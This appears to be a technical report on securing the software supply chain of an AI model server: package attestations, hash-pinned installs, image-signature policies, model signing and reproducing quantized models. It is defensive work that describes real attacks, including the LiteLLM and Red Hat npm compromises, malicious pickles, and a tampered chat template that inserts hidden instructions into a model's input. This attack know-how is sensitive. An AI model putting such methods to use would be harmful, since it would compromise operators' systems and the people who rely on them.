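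A SLSA statement covers a single build, but in-toto, the framework behind its format, can also cover a whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files must pass unchanged from one to the next. Nesbitt applies this to the backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A maintainer had added the malicious code while packing the release archive, so it was never in the Git repository. If a layout had required the packing step to start from exactly the files in the tagged source, verification would have failed. But someone has to write that rule beforehand, and that person might have been the malicious maintainer.

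### Signed statements on PyPI

Most of the server's Python packages come from PyPI, which has offered Trusted Publishing since April 2023. A maintainer registers a repository and workflow with PyPI. When the workflow runs, it presents the same kind of identity token that Sigstore uses, and PyPI gives it a short-lived credential for the upload, so the project no longer needs a permanent upload token that somebody could steal. Nesbitt lists GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState as the services PyPI accepts.

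Signed statements followed in November 2024. PyPI calls them attestations, and each file can have up to two:

- A publish statement identifies the Trusted Publisher that uploaded the file.
- A SLSA provenance statement links the file to its source commit, build platform and build instructions.

Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build the system, calls enabling it by default a key design constraint (*Attestations*, 2024). A project gets statements automatically if it publishes from GitHub Actions through Trusted Publishing with the standard upload action (PyPI, 2024). That action produces only the publish statement, which is the only one that pip's own wheel for version 26.2.2 has, according to Nesbitt. uv has also been able to upload statements since version 0.9.12 (uv *Changelog*, 2025).

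A publish statement ties a file to the workflow that uploaded it, which protects against later changes on a mirror. It does not show whether the workflow compiled the file from the repository's source or obtained it already built from elsewhere. According to PyPI's documentation, even a valid statement "does not tell the user whether they should trust" the repository it names.

#### The 14-day rule

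Until July 2026, a maintainer, or a thief with the maintainer's token, could add files to a release years after it was published. Many old releases lack a wheel for newer versions of Python, so a thief could add a malicious one to a release that people had used safely for years. A company that had pinned the version number without a digest would then install it.

PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that nobody is known to have exploited the earlier lack of a limit. Discussion of a limit began in January 2024, stalled because some projects used late uploads to support new versions of Python, and resumed after the LiteLLM attack of March 2026. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Across all of PyPI, a query in the forum thread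 *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* found 1,295 projects that had added a file that late in roughly a year.

PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because there is no formal way to ask whether a release is closed. The rule also does not block new releases, and the malicious LiteLLM versions of March and October 2026 all had new version numbers.

#### The security tab and its warnings

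When PyPI introduced signed statements, its website did little to help ordinary users understand them, as PyPI (2026) admitted when it announced a redesign in July. The new project pages went live in November with a security tab. According to PyPI (2026), "full provenance" on this tab means that every file in the release has at least one statement of either kind. A release can therefore have full provenance even if no statement describes how its files were built. "No provenance" means that no file has a statement, which is common for older releases and is not in itself a sign of malware.

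Four warnings cover the cases in between. Pogorelec (2026), in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, describes what sets them off:

- Incomplete provenance: only some of the release's files have statements.
- Inconsistent provenance: files in one release come from different repositories or build systems.
- Change of provenance: the release comes from a different repository or workflow than an earlier version.
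- Loss of provenance: the project used to provide statements and has stopped.

Renaming an organisation can trigger the third warning, so a warning calls for a closer look but does not prove an attack. Under these rules, the second batch of malicious Ultralytics files would have triggered a warning because the files had no statements. The first batch came from the usual workflow with valid statements, so it would probably have looked normal.

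The warnings appear at the top of the project's web page, where a person choosing a package can see them, but an automated build never opens that page. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that most users interviewed for the style guide behind the redesign put a package's usefulness ahead of its security.

### Whether pip and uv check the statements

Neither pip nor uv appears to check these statements by default as of November 2026. PyPI's *Consuming attestations* describes verification as a manual step with a separate program, `pypi-attestations`. In the forum thread *Ideas for client side package provenance checks*, a uv developer wrote that he wanted default checking and had it on his to-do list. The biggest obstacle was the lack of a stable Sigstore library in Rust, the language uv is written in. He wrote this no later than December 2025, so a newer uv may behave differently.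 A company can check by setting up a test index, offering a package with a deliberately wrong statement, and seeing whether it installs.

For now the engineer has to run the check. ONNX, a project that maintains a common file format for models, gives a command for its own releases. Here it is for a Windows wheel, with the address of the project's GitHub repository stored in `REPO`:

```
pypi-attestations verify pypi --repository "$REPO" \
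    pypi:onnx-1.20.1-cp313-cp313t-win_amd64.whl
```

The program downloads the wheel and its statements, checks that the publisher matches the given repository, and verifies the signatures.

The developer of a third-party checking script on PyPI warns that pip may choose packages again after the script's check and install slightly different ones. The engineer can avoid this by checking each file when writing the lock file, then installing with `--require-hashes`. A pylock.toml file can also record which publisher a file should come from. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that this record lets people verify the file's origin.

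### Mirrors and isolated clusters

A cluster with valuable weights may have no internet connection. Its servers then pull container images from a private registry and install Python packages from an internal mirror, which is a copy of the files the company needs.

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) disputes the view that signing is hardly worth the effort now that the big public registries are better protected, because a registry's protections do not carry over once somebody else distributes the files. For example, a server that downloads from a PyPI mirror gets both the file and its digest from the mirror, not from PyPI.

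If the mirror copies everything unchanged, including the signed statements and inclusion proofs, the servers can check the files without trusting the mirror's administrators, although the administrators can still hold back an update. The servers also need a copy of Sigstore's public keys, and somebody has to import a new copy whenever Sigstore changes them.

Statements easily get lost during delivery. Some private package indexes don't support them, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to publish Python packages with digital attestations* tells uv users to add `--no-attestations` for those indexes, because the upload may otherwise fail. Sigstore's signature for a container image is normally a separate object in the registry, so a tool that copies only the image doesn't copy the signature. Maintainers can also add a statement to a PyPI file after uploading it, so the mirror has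 to recheck files it already has for new statements.

It is often simpler to check each file once, before it enters the cluster. An import machine outside the cluster downloads each new file, compares it with the lock file and checks its provenance statement. The company then adds the file's digest to its own manifest and signs the manifest. SLSA's verification summary is a standard format for this kind of result. A trusted verifier examines several statements and signs one verdict for others to rely on.

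The servers now need only the company's public keys, and the company is now the trusted party for every file. Anyone who controls the import machine and enough signing keys can install any software on the whole cluster. The two-of-three rule for targets prevents someone who controls only the import machine from doing this, as long as the signers repeat some of the checks themselves. If the company recompiles or patches a package, the original statement no longer matches the file, and the company has to write its own.

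The mirror should never fetch missing packages from PyPI. Otherwise, an outsider could register the name of one of the company's internal packages there and wait for a server to install the outsider's version, an attack called dependency confusion. According to SLSA, a level 2 provenance statement is a good defence because the outsider cannot get one that points to the company's repository, but it only works if the installer or the import machine checks it.

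Expiry dates also need adjusting. If somebody carries updates into the cluster every Monday, a timestamp file that lasts one day will be out of date by Tuesday. The company can let it last ten days, which allows for a late delivery but also lets an attacker hide an update for that long. Alternatively, it can keep the timestamp key inside the cluster and sign daily there, but that signature shows only that the files are the latest to reach the cluster. In either case, the mirror should keep the original statements next to the files so that an auditor can later repeat the import checks on another machine.

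## Checking packages and container images before they run

The company can stop a bad file at two points before it runs. pip can check each Python package when the build machine installs it into the container image. The server can then check the finished image before starting a container from it.

### Hash-checked installation

On the build machine, the engineer installs from the lock file with this command:

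```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
    -r requirements.txt
```

pip has an optional hash-checking mode that requires an exact version and a digest for every package. pip stops with an error if an entry lacks either one or if an archive matches none of its listed digests. According to PyPA, pip also rejects digests from weak hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1.

Engineers run into this rule most easily through indirect dependencies. Suppose someone adds a logging package with the right digest but overlooks its dependency on a second package. pip won't install the second package without a digest to check it against, so it won't install the logging package either, and the image build fails until someone regenerates the lock file.

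In hash-checking mode, pip shows the digests of the packages it has fetched, which PyPA describes as a convenient way to start a list of digests. An engineer can quickly clear a hash-checking error by pasting the displayed digest into the lock file, but this approves whatever the package index sent.

The second option, `--only-binary :all:`, makes pip reject source archives, which can run code while pip builds them. Wheels have no build step. The option also keeps pip from installing an altered wheel that it had built from source and cached. When pip reuses such a wheel on the same machine, it checks the recorded digest of the original source archive against the lock file, so a wheel altered by an intruder could pass the check.

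Pip's strict mode rejects local directories and code fetched straight from Git, so some projects can't use it as it stands. With the new option `--no-require-hashes`, these projects can have pip check digests only where the file has them. In uv, according to the source code on docs.rs, `--require-hashes` also forbids Git dependencies, and `--no-verify-hashes` turns off checking altogether. A build script that contains either `--no-require-hashes` or `--no-verify-hashes` can still finish without an error, so both are worth looking for when reviewing one.

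### The LiteLLM attack of 24 March 2026

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM is an unusually good test of pinning because many users installed the package during the same few hours with very different version rules.

According to *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the attack began in the company's build system, which ran Trivy, a security scanner, without pinning its version. A compromised copy of Trivy could read the environment variables, which held long-lived credentials for PyPI and two container registries. The attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly, bypassing the company's release pipeline.

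*LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, explains that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` startup file, so the malware ran whenever Python started, even during installation. Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and environment variables. People noticed the attack because of a bug in the startup file. Each copy of Python that it launched read the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of resources.

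Sources disagree about how long the files were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published nine days after the attack, gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Both download counts may be right, because they cover periods of different length, but the quarantine times conflict. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure deserves more weight. A company searching its logs should still use the wider window that LiteLLM recommends, which runs to 16:00 UTC.

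#### Who received the malicious versions

FutureSearch looked up every package on PyPI that lists LiteLLM as a direct dependency and checked whether its version rule allowed the malicious releases:

| Version rule | Packages | Share | Allowed 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| Maximum version above 1.82 | 383 | 16% | Yes |
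| Maximum version below 1.82 | 74 | 3% | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | 9% | No |

The version rules of 88% of these packages allowed the malware to be installed, but this figure doesn't measure how many machines installed it. Library authors usually leave the version open on purpose so that an application can combine many libraries without conflicts. The application's developer is supposed to pin exact versions in a lock file. A lock file made before the attack protected its users even if the rules in the table allowed the malware. It did not protect people who installed the developer's own library from PyPI, because pip reads that library's published version rule, not the developer's lock file.

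PyPI estimates from download rates that between 40 and 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. People downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 a minute. The estimate is rough, since a download may come from a mirror or a malware scanner, and the normal rate is a weekly average. Still, it suggests that roughly half of the installations had some kind of pin that kept the malicious versions out.

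An exact version number would have been enough in this attack, because the malicious releases had new numbers. A digest helps when the attacker can supply a different file under an accepted name. In December 2022, for example, a malicious PyPI package called torchtriton took the place of a PyTorch component with the same name.

The version rules and download rates are better evidence for pinning than LiteLLM's official container image, which is often cited as a pinning success. LiteLLM says the image was unaffected because its build pins its dependencies, but it also says the image does not rely on the PyPI packages in question, so it might have been unaffected even without pins. The attackers may also have had the chance to replace the image, since the exposed credentials included those for publishing images and an image tag can be moved to a different image.

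#### Waiting before an upgrade

Pinning doesn't settle when to accept a new version, and a company that regenerated its lock file while the malicious version was available on 24 March would have pinned the malware. PyPI recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore anything uploaded in the last few days. In uv, `exclude-newer = "P3D"` sets a three-day cooldown, and pip has a similar option, `uploaded-prior-to`. Three days would have been more than enough in this case, since PyPI received the first report after 79 minutes.

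A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, though the update services Dependabot and Renovate skip it for those by default. An attacker who stays hidden for longer than the cooldown still gets through. Relying on informal warnings would be unwise, because LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that bots posted hundreds of spam comments on the GitHub pages where users were trying to warn each other.

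### Deciding which signer to accept

A container image can pass every package check and still be the wrong image, for instance if someone moves its tag after the build, so the server also has to check the image's signature.

LiteLLM has signed its images with a long-lived key since version 1.83.0, using cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool. LiteLLM tells users to fetch the public key from a specific Git commit, because nobody can change a commit without changing its ID. Users can also fetch the key from a release tag, but then the check depends on the rules that stop people from moving tags.

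With keyless signing, the company compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expects. Suppose it builds its image from the protected main branch, using a workflow called `image.yml`. The engineer can check one image like this:

```
cosign verify \
    --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" \
    --certificate-identity "$IDENTITY" \
    registry.example/inference@sha256:2cf24dba…9824
```

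`ISSUER` is the service that vouched for the build job, in this case GitHub Actions. `IDENTITY` contains the repository, the workflow and the branch.

The value of the check depends on how exact the expected identity is. Here are a strict rule and a loose one, without the web address that comes before each:

```
# strict: one repository, one workflow, one branch
subject: example-co/inference/.github/workflows/image.yml@refs/heads/main

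# loose: anything built anywhere in the organisation
subjectRegExp: example-co/.*/.github/workflows/.*@.*
```

It is easy to write a rule that accepts more than intended. In the policy tool Kubewarden, specifying the repository is optional, so a rule that omits it can accept any repository with the right owner (*Verify image signatures*).

Patterns can also reject identities they should accept. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* gives an example meant to cover a whole organisation, but it uses asterisks as wildcards in a field that takes regular expressions. In a regular expression, an asterisk after a slash means "any number of slashes", so the example does not match an ordinary repository. An engineer should test each pattern with one identity it should accept and several it should refuse.

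#### A case that separates the two rules

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account that the attackers compromised through a malicious extension for the VS Code editor.

The account could not push directly to the main branch, which required a review. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), an analysis by the security firm BoostSecurity, describes how the attackers avoided that review. They created a temporary branch and added a workflow file with the same name as the real release workflow, set to run on any push. The workflow requested an identity token from GitHub, exchanged it for the right to publish, and uploaded the packages. One of these branches existed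 for about a second.

npm accepted the uploads. As GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) sets out, a maintainer registers an organisation, a repository, a workflow's file name and an environment name. There is no field for the branch. A project can still restrict the branch by requiring a GitHub environment that only certain branches may use. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had not set this up, because uploads from arbitrary branches succeeded, but it had not seen the configuration itself.

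The packages had valid provenance statements, and those statements were accurate. For one package the statement gave the right repository, the expected workflow name and the branch `refs/heads/oidc-61fff775`. The loose rule above would accept such an identity. The strict rule would refuse it, because the branch is not `refs/heads/main`. (The rules above are for container images, but a Sigstore certificate describes the workflow and branch in the same form for both.)

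The method used against Red Hat also worked against SAP. Endor Labs' *Mini Shai Hulud npm worm hits SAP developer packages* describes attackers who took over an SAP developer's account, changed a release workflow on a branch other than main, and published three packages from it.

npm has since made this harder. According to npm]'s *Trusted publishers*, publisher settings created after 3 September 2026 allow staged publishing by default, in which a maintainer has to approve a release before it appears, and direct publishing is a separate choice. Older settings still allow direct publishing.

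Chainguard, a company that sells hardened container images, publishes a strict rule in its instructions for verifying them. The rule accepts Chainguard's signatures only from one repository, one workflow file and the main branch. Projects that release from tags also need to restrict who can create them, because anyone who can create a tag could otherwise imitate a release. No rule of this kind helps if the attacker controls the approved pipeline, as happened when LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed a malicious release in October 2026.

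### Refusing everything else with an admission controller

With one server, the company can put the `cosign` command in the script that starts the container. A cluster needs a check that nobody can forget to run. Most clusters use Kubernetes, software that decides which machine runs each container. Kubernetes can send every request to an outside program, called an admission controller, for approval before acting on it.

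Sigstore's policy controller is one example. When someone asks to start a container, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It replaces the image's tag with the digest that the tag currently points to, so that the image cannot change after the check.
2. It finds every policy whose name pattern matches the image.
3. For each of these policies, it looks for a valid signature or statement from at least one accepted signer.
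4. It admits the image only if every matching policy succeeds.

An image must satisfy every policy that applies to it but needs only one accepted signer within each, so adding a lenient signer to a strict policy defeats it, while adding a separate lenient policy does no harm. The controller also has a setting that accepts an image without any signature, intended for helper containers that nobody signs. If this setting is added to a policy meant to require signatures, the policy's other entries no longer have any effect.

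By default, the controller refuses any image that matches no policy, so the company only has to list what it accepts. Chainguard's *How to Install Policy Controller* demonstrates this with a request to run the nginx web server on a cluster without policies. The controller rejects the request with the message "no matching policies" and the image's digest.

The controller checks only namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that have a particular label, so anyone allowed to create a namespace without the label can run any image there. An administrator can instead make the controller cover every namespace that isn't exempted, although Sigstore warns that this may cause problems in the namespaces Kubernetes itself needs.

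A policy that requires a provenance statement also needs a rule about the statement's contents. Otherwise, the controller checks only that an accepted signer has supplied a statement. The company can also add a rule about the image's configuration file, for example to refuse any image that would run with administrator rights.

An admission controller checks only requests that go through Kubernetes. Someone with administrator rights on a machine can start a container there directly, so the company also has to limit who can log in to the machines.

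### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has run this kind of check across its data centres for years on Borg, the internal system that inspired many of the ideas in Kubernetes. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) puts the scale at more than 4 billion containers a week.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, in a text last updated in May 2024, describes the check as a defence against insiders, including outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. Every service runs under an identity, and other services use that identity to decide which data it may read. The service's owner writes a policy for the identity. By default the policy has three requirements:

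- Google can trace the container image back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a defined place in the main repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it.
- The job's configuration, including its command-line options, has gone through the same review.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks the policy before starting the job or issuing the certificate that the job needs to prove its identity to other services. An engineer with permission to start jobs therefore can't start an unreviewed program that reads user data. Changing the policy also requires a review, so the engineer can't relax it alone.

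A second process runs at least once a day and looks for jobs that no longer meet their policy, for example because the policy changed after they started. It notifies the service's owner but does not stop the job. In an emergency, an engineer can skip the first check by giving a written reason. Google then logs the job with a copy of its code and alerts the central security team and the service's owner.

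Two exceptions matter for AI. Google often can't apply the same review to every change in the open-source code it imports, and most of the example server's Python packages are this kind of code. The document also says that review before deployment does not suit the "iterative development of machine learning code", an exception that covers training clusters. Google uses other controls for such development but doesn't describe them.

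Tying the policy to a job's identity allows stricter rules for some jobs than for others. Google lets development jobs without access to sensitive data run under looser rules. An AI developer could let researchers run unreviewed code on small models, but require reviewed code for any job whose identity can read the most valuable weights. This would slow work on the largest models, where a researcher may want to change a script mid-run.

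For companies starting out, Lees and Chuvakin suggest a trial mode that only records what the policy would have blocked. The first rule they suggest enforcing is that every production image has a signature from the approved build system. Companies can add further checks later. Google had mixed results with the trial mode. Its staff spent more time repairing problems than preventing them, so its new projects now typically start with enforcement almost immediately.

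### What AI developers have published

AI developers have published much less about this than Google has about Borg. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights, stricter change management, and a list of programs approved to run on endpoints, which usually means employees' computers. These controls are similar in aim to binary authorization, but Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how the code for a training job is approved.

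OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research clusters use Kubernetes admission policies to limit the privileges and network access of containers. Restricting what a container can do once it runs helps protect the model weights from theft, but it doesn't establish who built the image or whether anyone reviewed its code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets fairly general security requirements for its more capable models.

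The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links levels of model capability to security levels that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each of RAND's five levels describes the attackers that a developer should be able to withstand. For example, level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommends keeping the weights on few systems, hardening the software interfaces to them, and eventually decrypting them only inside isolated hardware that runs code approved in advance. This last measure would need a manifest of the approved code.

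In 2024, NIST published voluntary guidance for generative AI as a supplement to its secure software development framework. It recommends that developers verify the integrity and provenance of models and other AI components before using them, protect code and weights from unauthorized changes, and provide digests or signatures for the models they release. It doesn't specify how. Hash-checked installation and an admission controller would both be reasonable ways to follow the guidance, but a company could also claim to follow it with much weaker checks.

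The developers, including Google, are all describing their own practices. Many companies also have outside auditors examine their security controls, for example to produce a SOC 2 report. Such an audit covers controls that the company itself has described, and the company usually shows the full report only to customers under a confidentiality agreement. A more direct test would be to give an outside team an ordinary researcher's account and ask it to try to start an unreviewed program that can read the weights. The team could also count how often staff used the emergency override in the past year and check whether anyone followed up on the reasons they gave.

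## Checking model weights and the code shipped with them

The image that the server has just checked usually doesn't contain the model. Because weights files are so large, companies tend to keep them in separate storage and mount them into the container when it starts, so the image's digest doesn't cover them. The model needs its own manifest, preferably one its developer has signed.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

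In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature over a list of all the model's files. The signature goes into a separate file, often called `model.sig`, so nobody has to repackage the model. Simplified, that file looks like this inside:

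```
model.sig (the bundle)
    verification material: certificate and log entry, or public key
    envelope
        signature over the whole statement
        statement
            config.json                 digest
            tokenizer.json              digest
            model-00001.safetensors     digest
            model-00002.safetensors     digest
```

The statement is the manifest, in the same in-toto format as provenance statements. The envelope holds the statement and its signature, and the bundle adds what a checker needs to verify them. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then combine signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights with an old tokenizer.

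The signer can use a bare key pair, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from the company's own certificate authority, or Sigstore's keyless signing. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the reference tool, also supports keys on hardware devices. A bundle made with a bare key may include the public key, but the checker still needs a copy from another source.

The tool first verifies the signature on the statement. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the two lists.

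### Verifying a Granite model

IBM signs models in its open-weight Granite family this way, although IBM still calls the feature experimental. Suppose the company's server runs one of them. The engineer downloads the repository with Git and makes sure that the real weights have arrived, since Git often stores a short text pointer in place of a large file. With the address of IBM's login service in `PROVIDER`, the engineer then runs this in the model's directory:

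```
model_signing verify sigstore . \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER" \
  --ignore-paths .gitattributes \
  --ignore-paths .git \
  --signature model.sig
```

The expected identity is an IBM account, and the identity provider is IBM's own login service. A successful check means that somebody who could log in to that account signed these files. Unlike the strict rule for container images, this identity doesn't include a repository, workflow or branch, so the signature doesn't show how IBM produced the weights.

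Red Hat's example signs a copy of granite-3.2-2b-instruct, verifies it, deletes `config.json` and verifies it again. The second check reports a mismatch. Every engineer would benefit from running this test on their own setup. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 of the signing tool fixed a bug that made the command report success even when verification had failed. A deployment script that relied on the earlier version would have accepted any model.

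#### Files on ignored paths

The command skips `.git` because that directory holds Git's own working data, which differs between copies. Sigstore's source code shows that by default the tool does not hash `.git/`, `.gitattributes`, `.github/` or `.gitignore`.

Verification fails if an intruder adds `extra.py` next to the weights, because the file isn't on the signed list, but it succeeds if the intruder puts the same file in `.git/`. The file does no harm until some program reads it, but Git runs scripts from `.git/hooks` at certain moments, and a setting in `.git/config` can make Git launch other programs. A script planted in `.git/hooks` could run the next time the engineer updates the model. Ordinary cloning doesn't copy hooks from the remote repository, so the danger comes from someone who can write to the local copy, or from an archive that includes the `.git` directory. The engineer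 can avoid this danger by copying the model to a fresh directory without `.git` and verifying that copy.

Signers can leave out other files too. Since version 1.1.0, signatures have recorded which files the signer left out, and the checker can skip those files automatically. Skipping a file is harmless if it is a README but not if it is Python code, so the engineer should read the list before accepting it.

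The option `--ignore_unsigned_files` is riskier, because it accepts any extra file in the directory. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many programs use to load models, normally looks for `model.safetensors` before it tries older formats. If the signed model uses an older format, an intruder can add a `model.safetensors` file. Every signed file would still match, and the server would load the intruder's weights.

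The admission controller described earlier examines only container images, so a cluster also needs a way to enforce this check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a Kubernetes add-on that validates signed models.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and users can download the signature and verify it with the same open-source tool. But under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the same service as the model, so a company should confirm the certificate once through another channel and keep its own copy.

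The badge does not necessarily mean that a model's original developer signed the files. In NVIDIA's example, users verify a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with NVIDIA's certificate. This establishes that NVIDIA published the files, but to check whether they match Meta's release, a user would need a signature or digest from Meta.

Nobody seems to have published a count of public models with OpenSSF signatures. The closest figures concern an older method, in which developers sign their Git commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%) on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Outsiders could not fully check even those signatures because, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys. Both studies predate the OpenSSF format, but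 IBM and NVIDIA are still the only large publishers for which this report found documented use of it.

OpenSSF suggests that sites like Hugging Face could sign each model during upload and display the result. Adoption would rise quickly, but the site would sign whatever it received, including a model uploaded with a stolen password. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes signing inside the training job instead, so that the ordinary command for saving a model also signs it.

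### Files that run code or change the answers

A model's directory contains more than numbers, and some of its files can run commands on the server.

Older PyTorch weights are pickle files. A pickle is a series of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Those instructions can call almost any function, so loading the file can run its author's code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default allows only a limited set of operations when it loads a pickle, but many programs turn that protection off for compatibility. A signature ties the code in a pickle to a signer but doesn't make the file safe to open.

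The safetensors format removes the problem for weights because its files contain nothing to execute. Each file starts with a short JSON header that gives the name, type, shape and position of every tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's weights), and the rest is raw numbers. Safetensors became Hugging Face's default in 2023, yet *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models, counts it in only 6.6% of models released with weights. That is surprisingly low for a default format, and the study's detection method may have missed some. A company can still refuse pickles or convert them to safetensors on an isolated machine.

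Some models need Python code that the Transformers library doesn't have. Their `config.json` points to a Python file, which the library runs if the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. That file can be in a different repository. The signed `config.json` then still matches the manifest, but the signature doesn't cover the code, which may change later. The engineer should copy the code into the model's directory, point `config.json` to the copy, review both and sign a new manifest.

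Other files can change the model's behaviour without running commands. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model processes, so an altered tokenizer can give the model different words from those the user typed. The chat template is a small program that arranges the conversation in the form the model expects. An intruder could edit it to add a hidden instruction whenever a message mentions a certain company. In 2024, researchers found that the Python package llama-cpp-python ran these templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could also execute commands. Configuration files control settings such as where the model stops writing. Checking against a manifest that lists only the weights would not detect changes to any of these files.

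### Quantized and fine-tuned copies

Many users run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files the developer signed. Quantizing saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. At about four bits per weight instead of 16, a 140 GB model shrinks to roughly 40 GB. This changes almost every byte, so the copy won't match the developer's digests, and the developer often doesn't know the person who made it.

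Whoever quantizes a model can sign the quantized copy, but the signature shows only who made it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest person can sign a backdoored file just as validly. To check whether the copy comes from the signed original, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare digests.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with files in GGUF, the format used by the popular program llama.cpp. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded everything needed to repeat with confidence the process that produced the files, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. By the study's more generous rule, the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198.

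They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories, two for each model. Using only the information on the model cards, they failed on every four-bit file. Two facts were missing:

- Quantizers often keep some tensors at higher precision, and the cards did not list which ones.
- Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. This slightly changes the results and sometimes the stored weights.

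With both supplied, seven of the eight files matched on ordinary x86 processors. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set, and none of the builds tested reproduced it. The result was similar for IBM's granite-4.2-3b. The card alone was enough to reproduce 263 of the 363 tensors in its four-bit version, and adding the list of precisions made it possible to reproduce all 363.

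The calibration file records which weights matter most, based on running the model over sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and got values that differed by about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. The person who makes the quantized copy therefore has to publish the calibration file itself.

A signed link from a quantized Granite model to its parent should contain at least these entries:

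| Entry | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Digest of the quantized file | The copy that users download |
| Digest of the parent's weights | The signed original |
| Precision of every tensor | The exact recipe, which a name like "Q4_K_M" leaves open |
| Digest of the calibration file | The importance of each weight |
| llama.cpp version, compiler, processor type and rounding setting | The build environment |
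| Digests of the tokenizer, chat template and metadata | Everything besides the weights |

The last row is easy to neglect. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, because llama.cpp writes a local file path into the metadata, which would make otherwise identical files differ. GGUF metadata also includes the chat template, so anyone who copies their comparison has to check the template separately.

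Accepting a near match would avoid some of this work, but it leaves room for tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, ordinary differences between builds could hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and a carefully targeted edit passed the statistical test. The company's simplest course is to verify IBM's signature on the full-precision model, quantize it on two of its own machines with operation merging switched off, and sign the result if the digests agree. Switching off merging made no measurable difference to quality in the one model Liu and Tsai checked for this.

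Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, is harder to repeat because it costs much more and GPU arithmetic can vary from run to run. A fine-tuned copy also needs a new manifest and a signed link with the digests of the parent and the training data, but a checker usually has to trust whoever ran the job. Some methods leave the parent's weights unchanged and put all changes in a small extra file called an adapter. The developer's signature then stays valid for the parent, and the company signs only the adapter, together with the parent's digest.

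The OpenSSF format has no settled place for such links yet. In December 2025 a contributor, ralphbean (2025), proposed excluding files that contain other signed statements from the model's signature by default. People could then add statements later without invalidating the model's signature, but each statement would need its own signature and check.

### What it costs to hash 140 GB

A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB, and a checker has to read all of it. At 1 GB per second, a single process needs 140 seconds to do so.

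Several processors cannot share the work of computing one file's SHA-256 hash, because each step needs the result of the one before. A signer can instead divide the files into shards and hash each shard separately. The OpenSSF tool supports this, with a default shard size of 1 GB. Eight processes can then hash 140 shards in 18 rounds of about a second each, if the storage can supply 8 GB per second.

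| Method | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|
| One process at 0.33 GB/s | 7 minutes |
| One process at 1 GB/s | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Eight processes at 1 GB/s each | 18 seconds |
| The same eight processes with storage that delivers 3 GB/s | 47 seconds |

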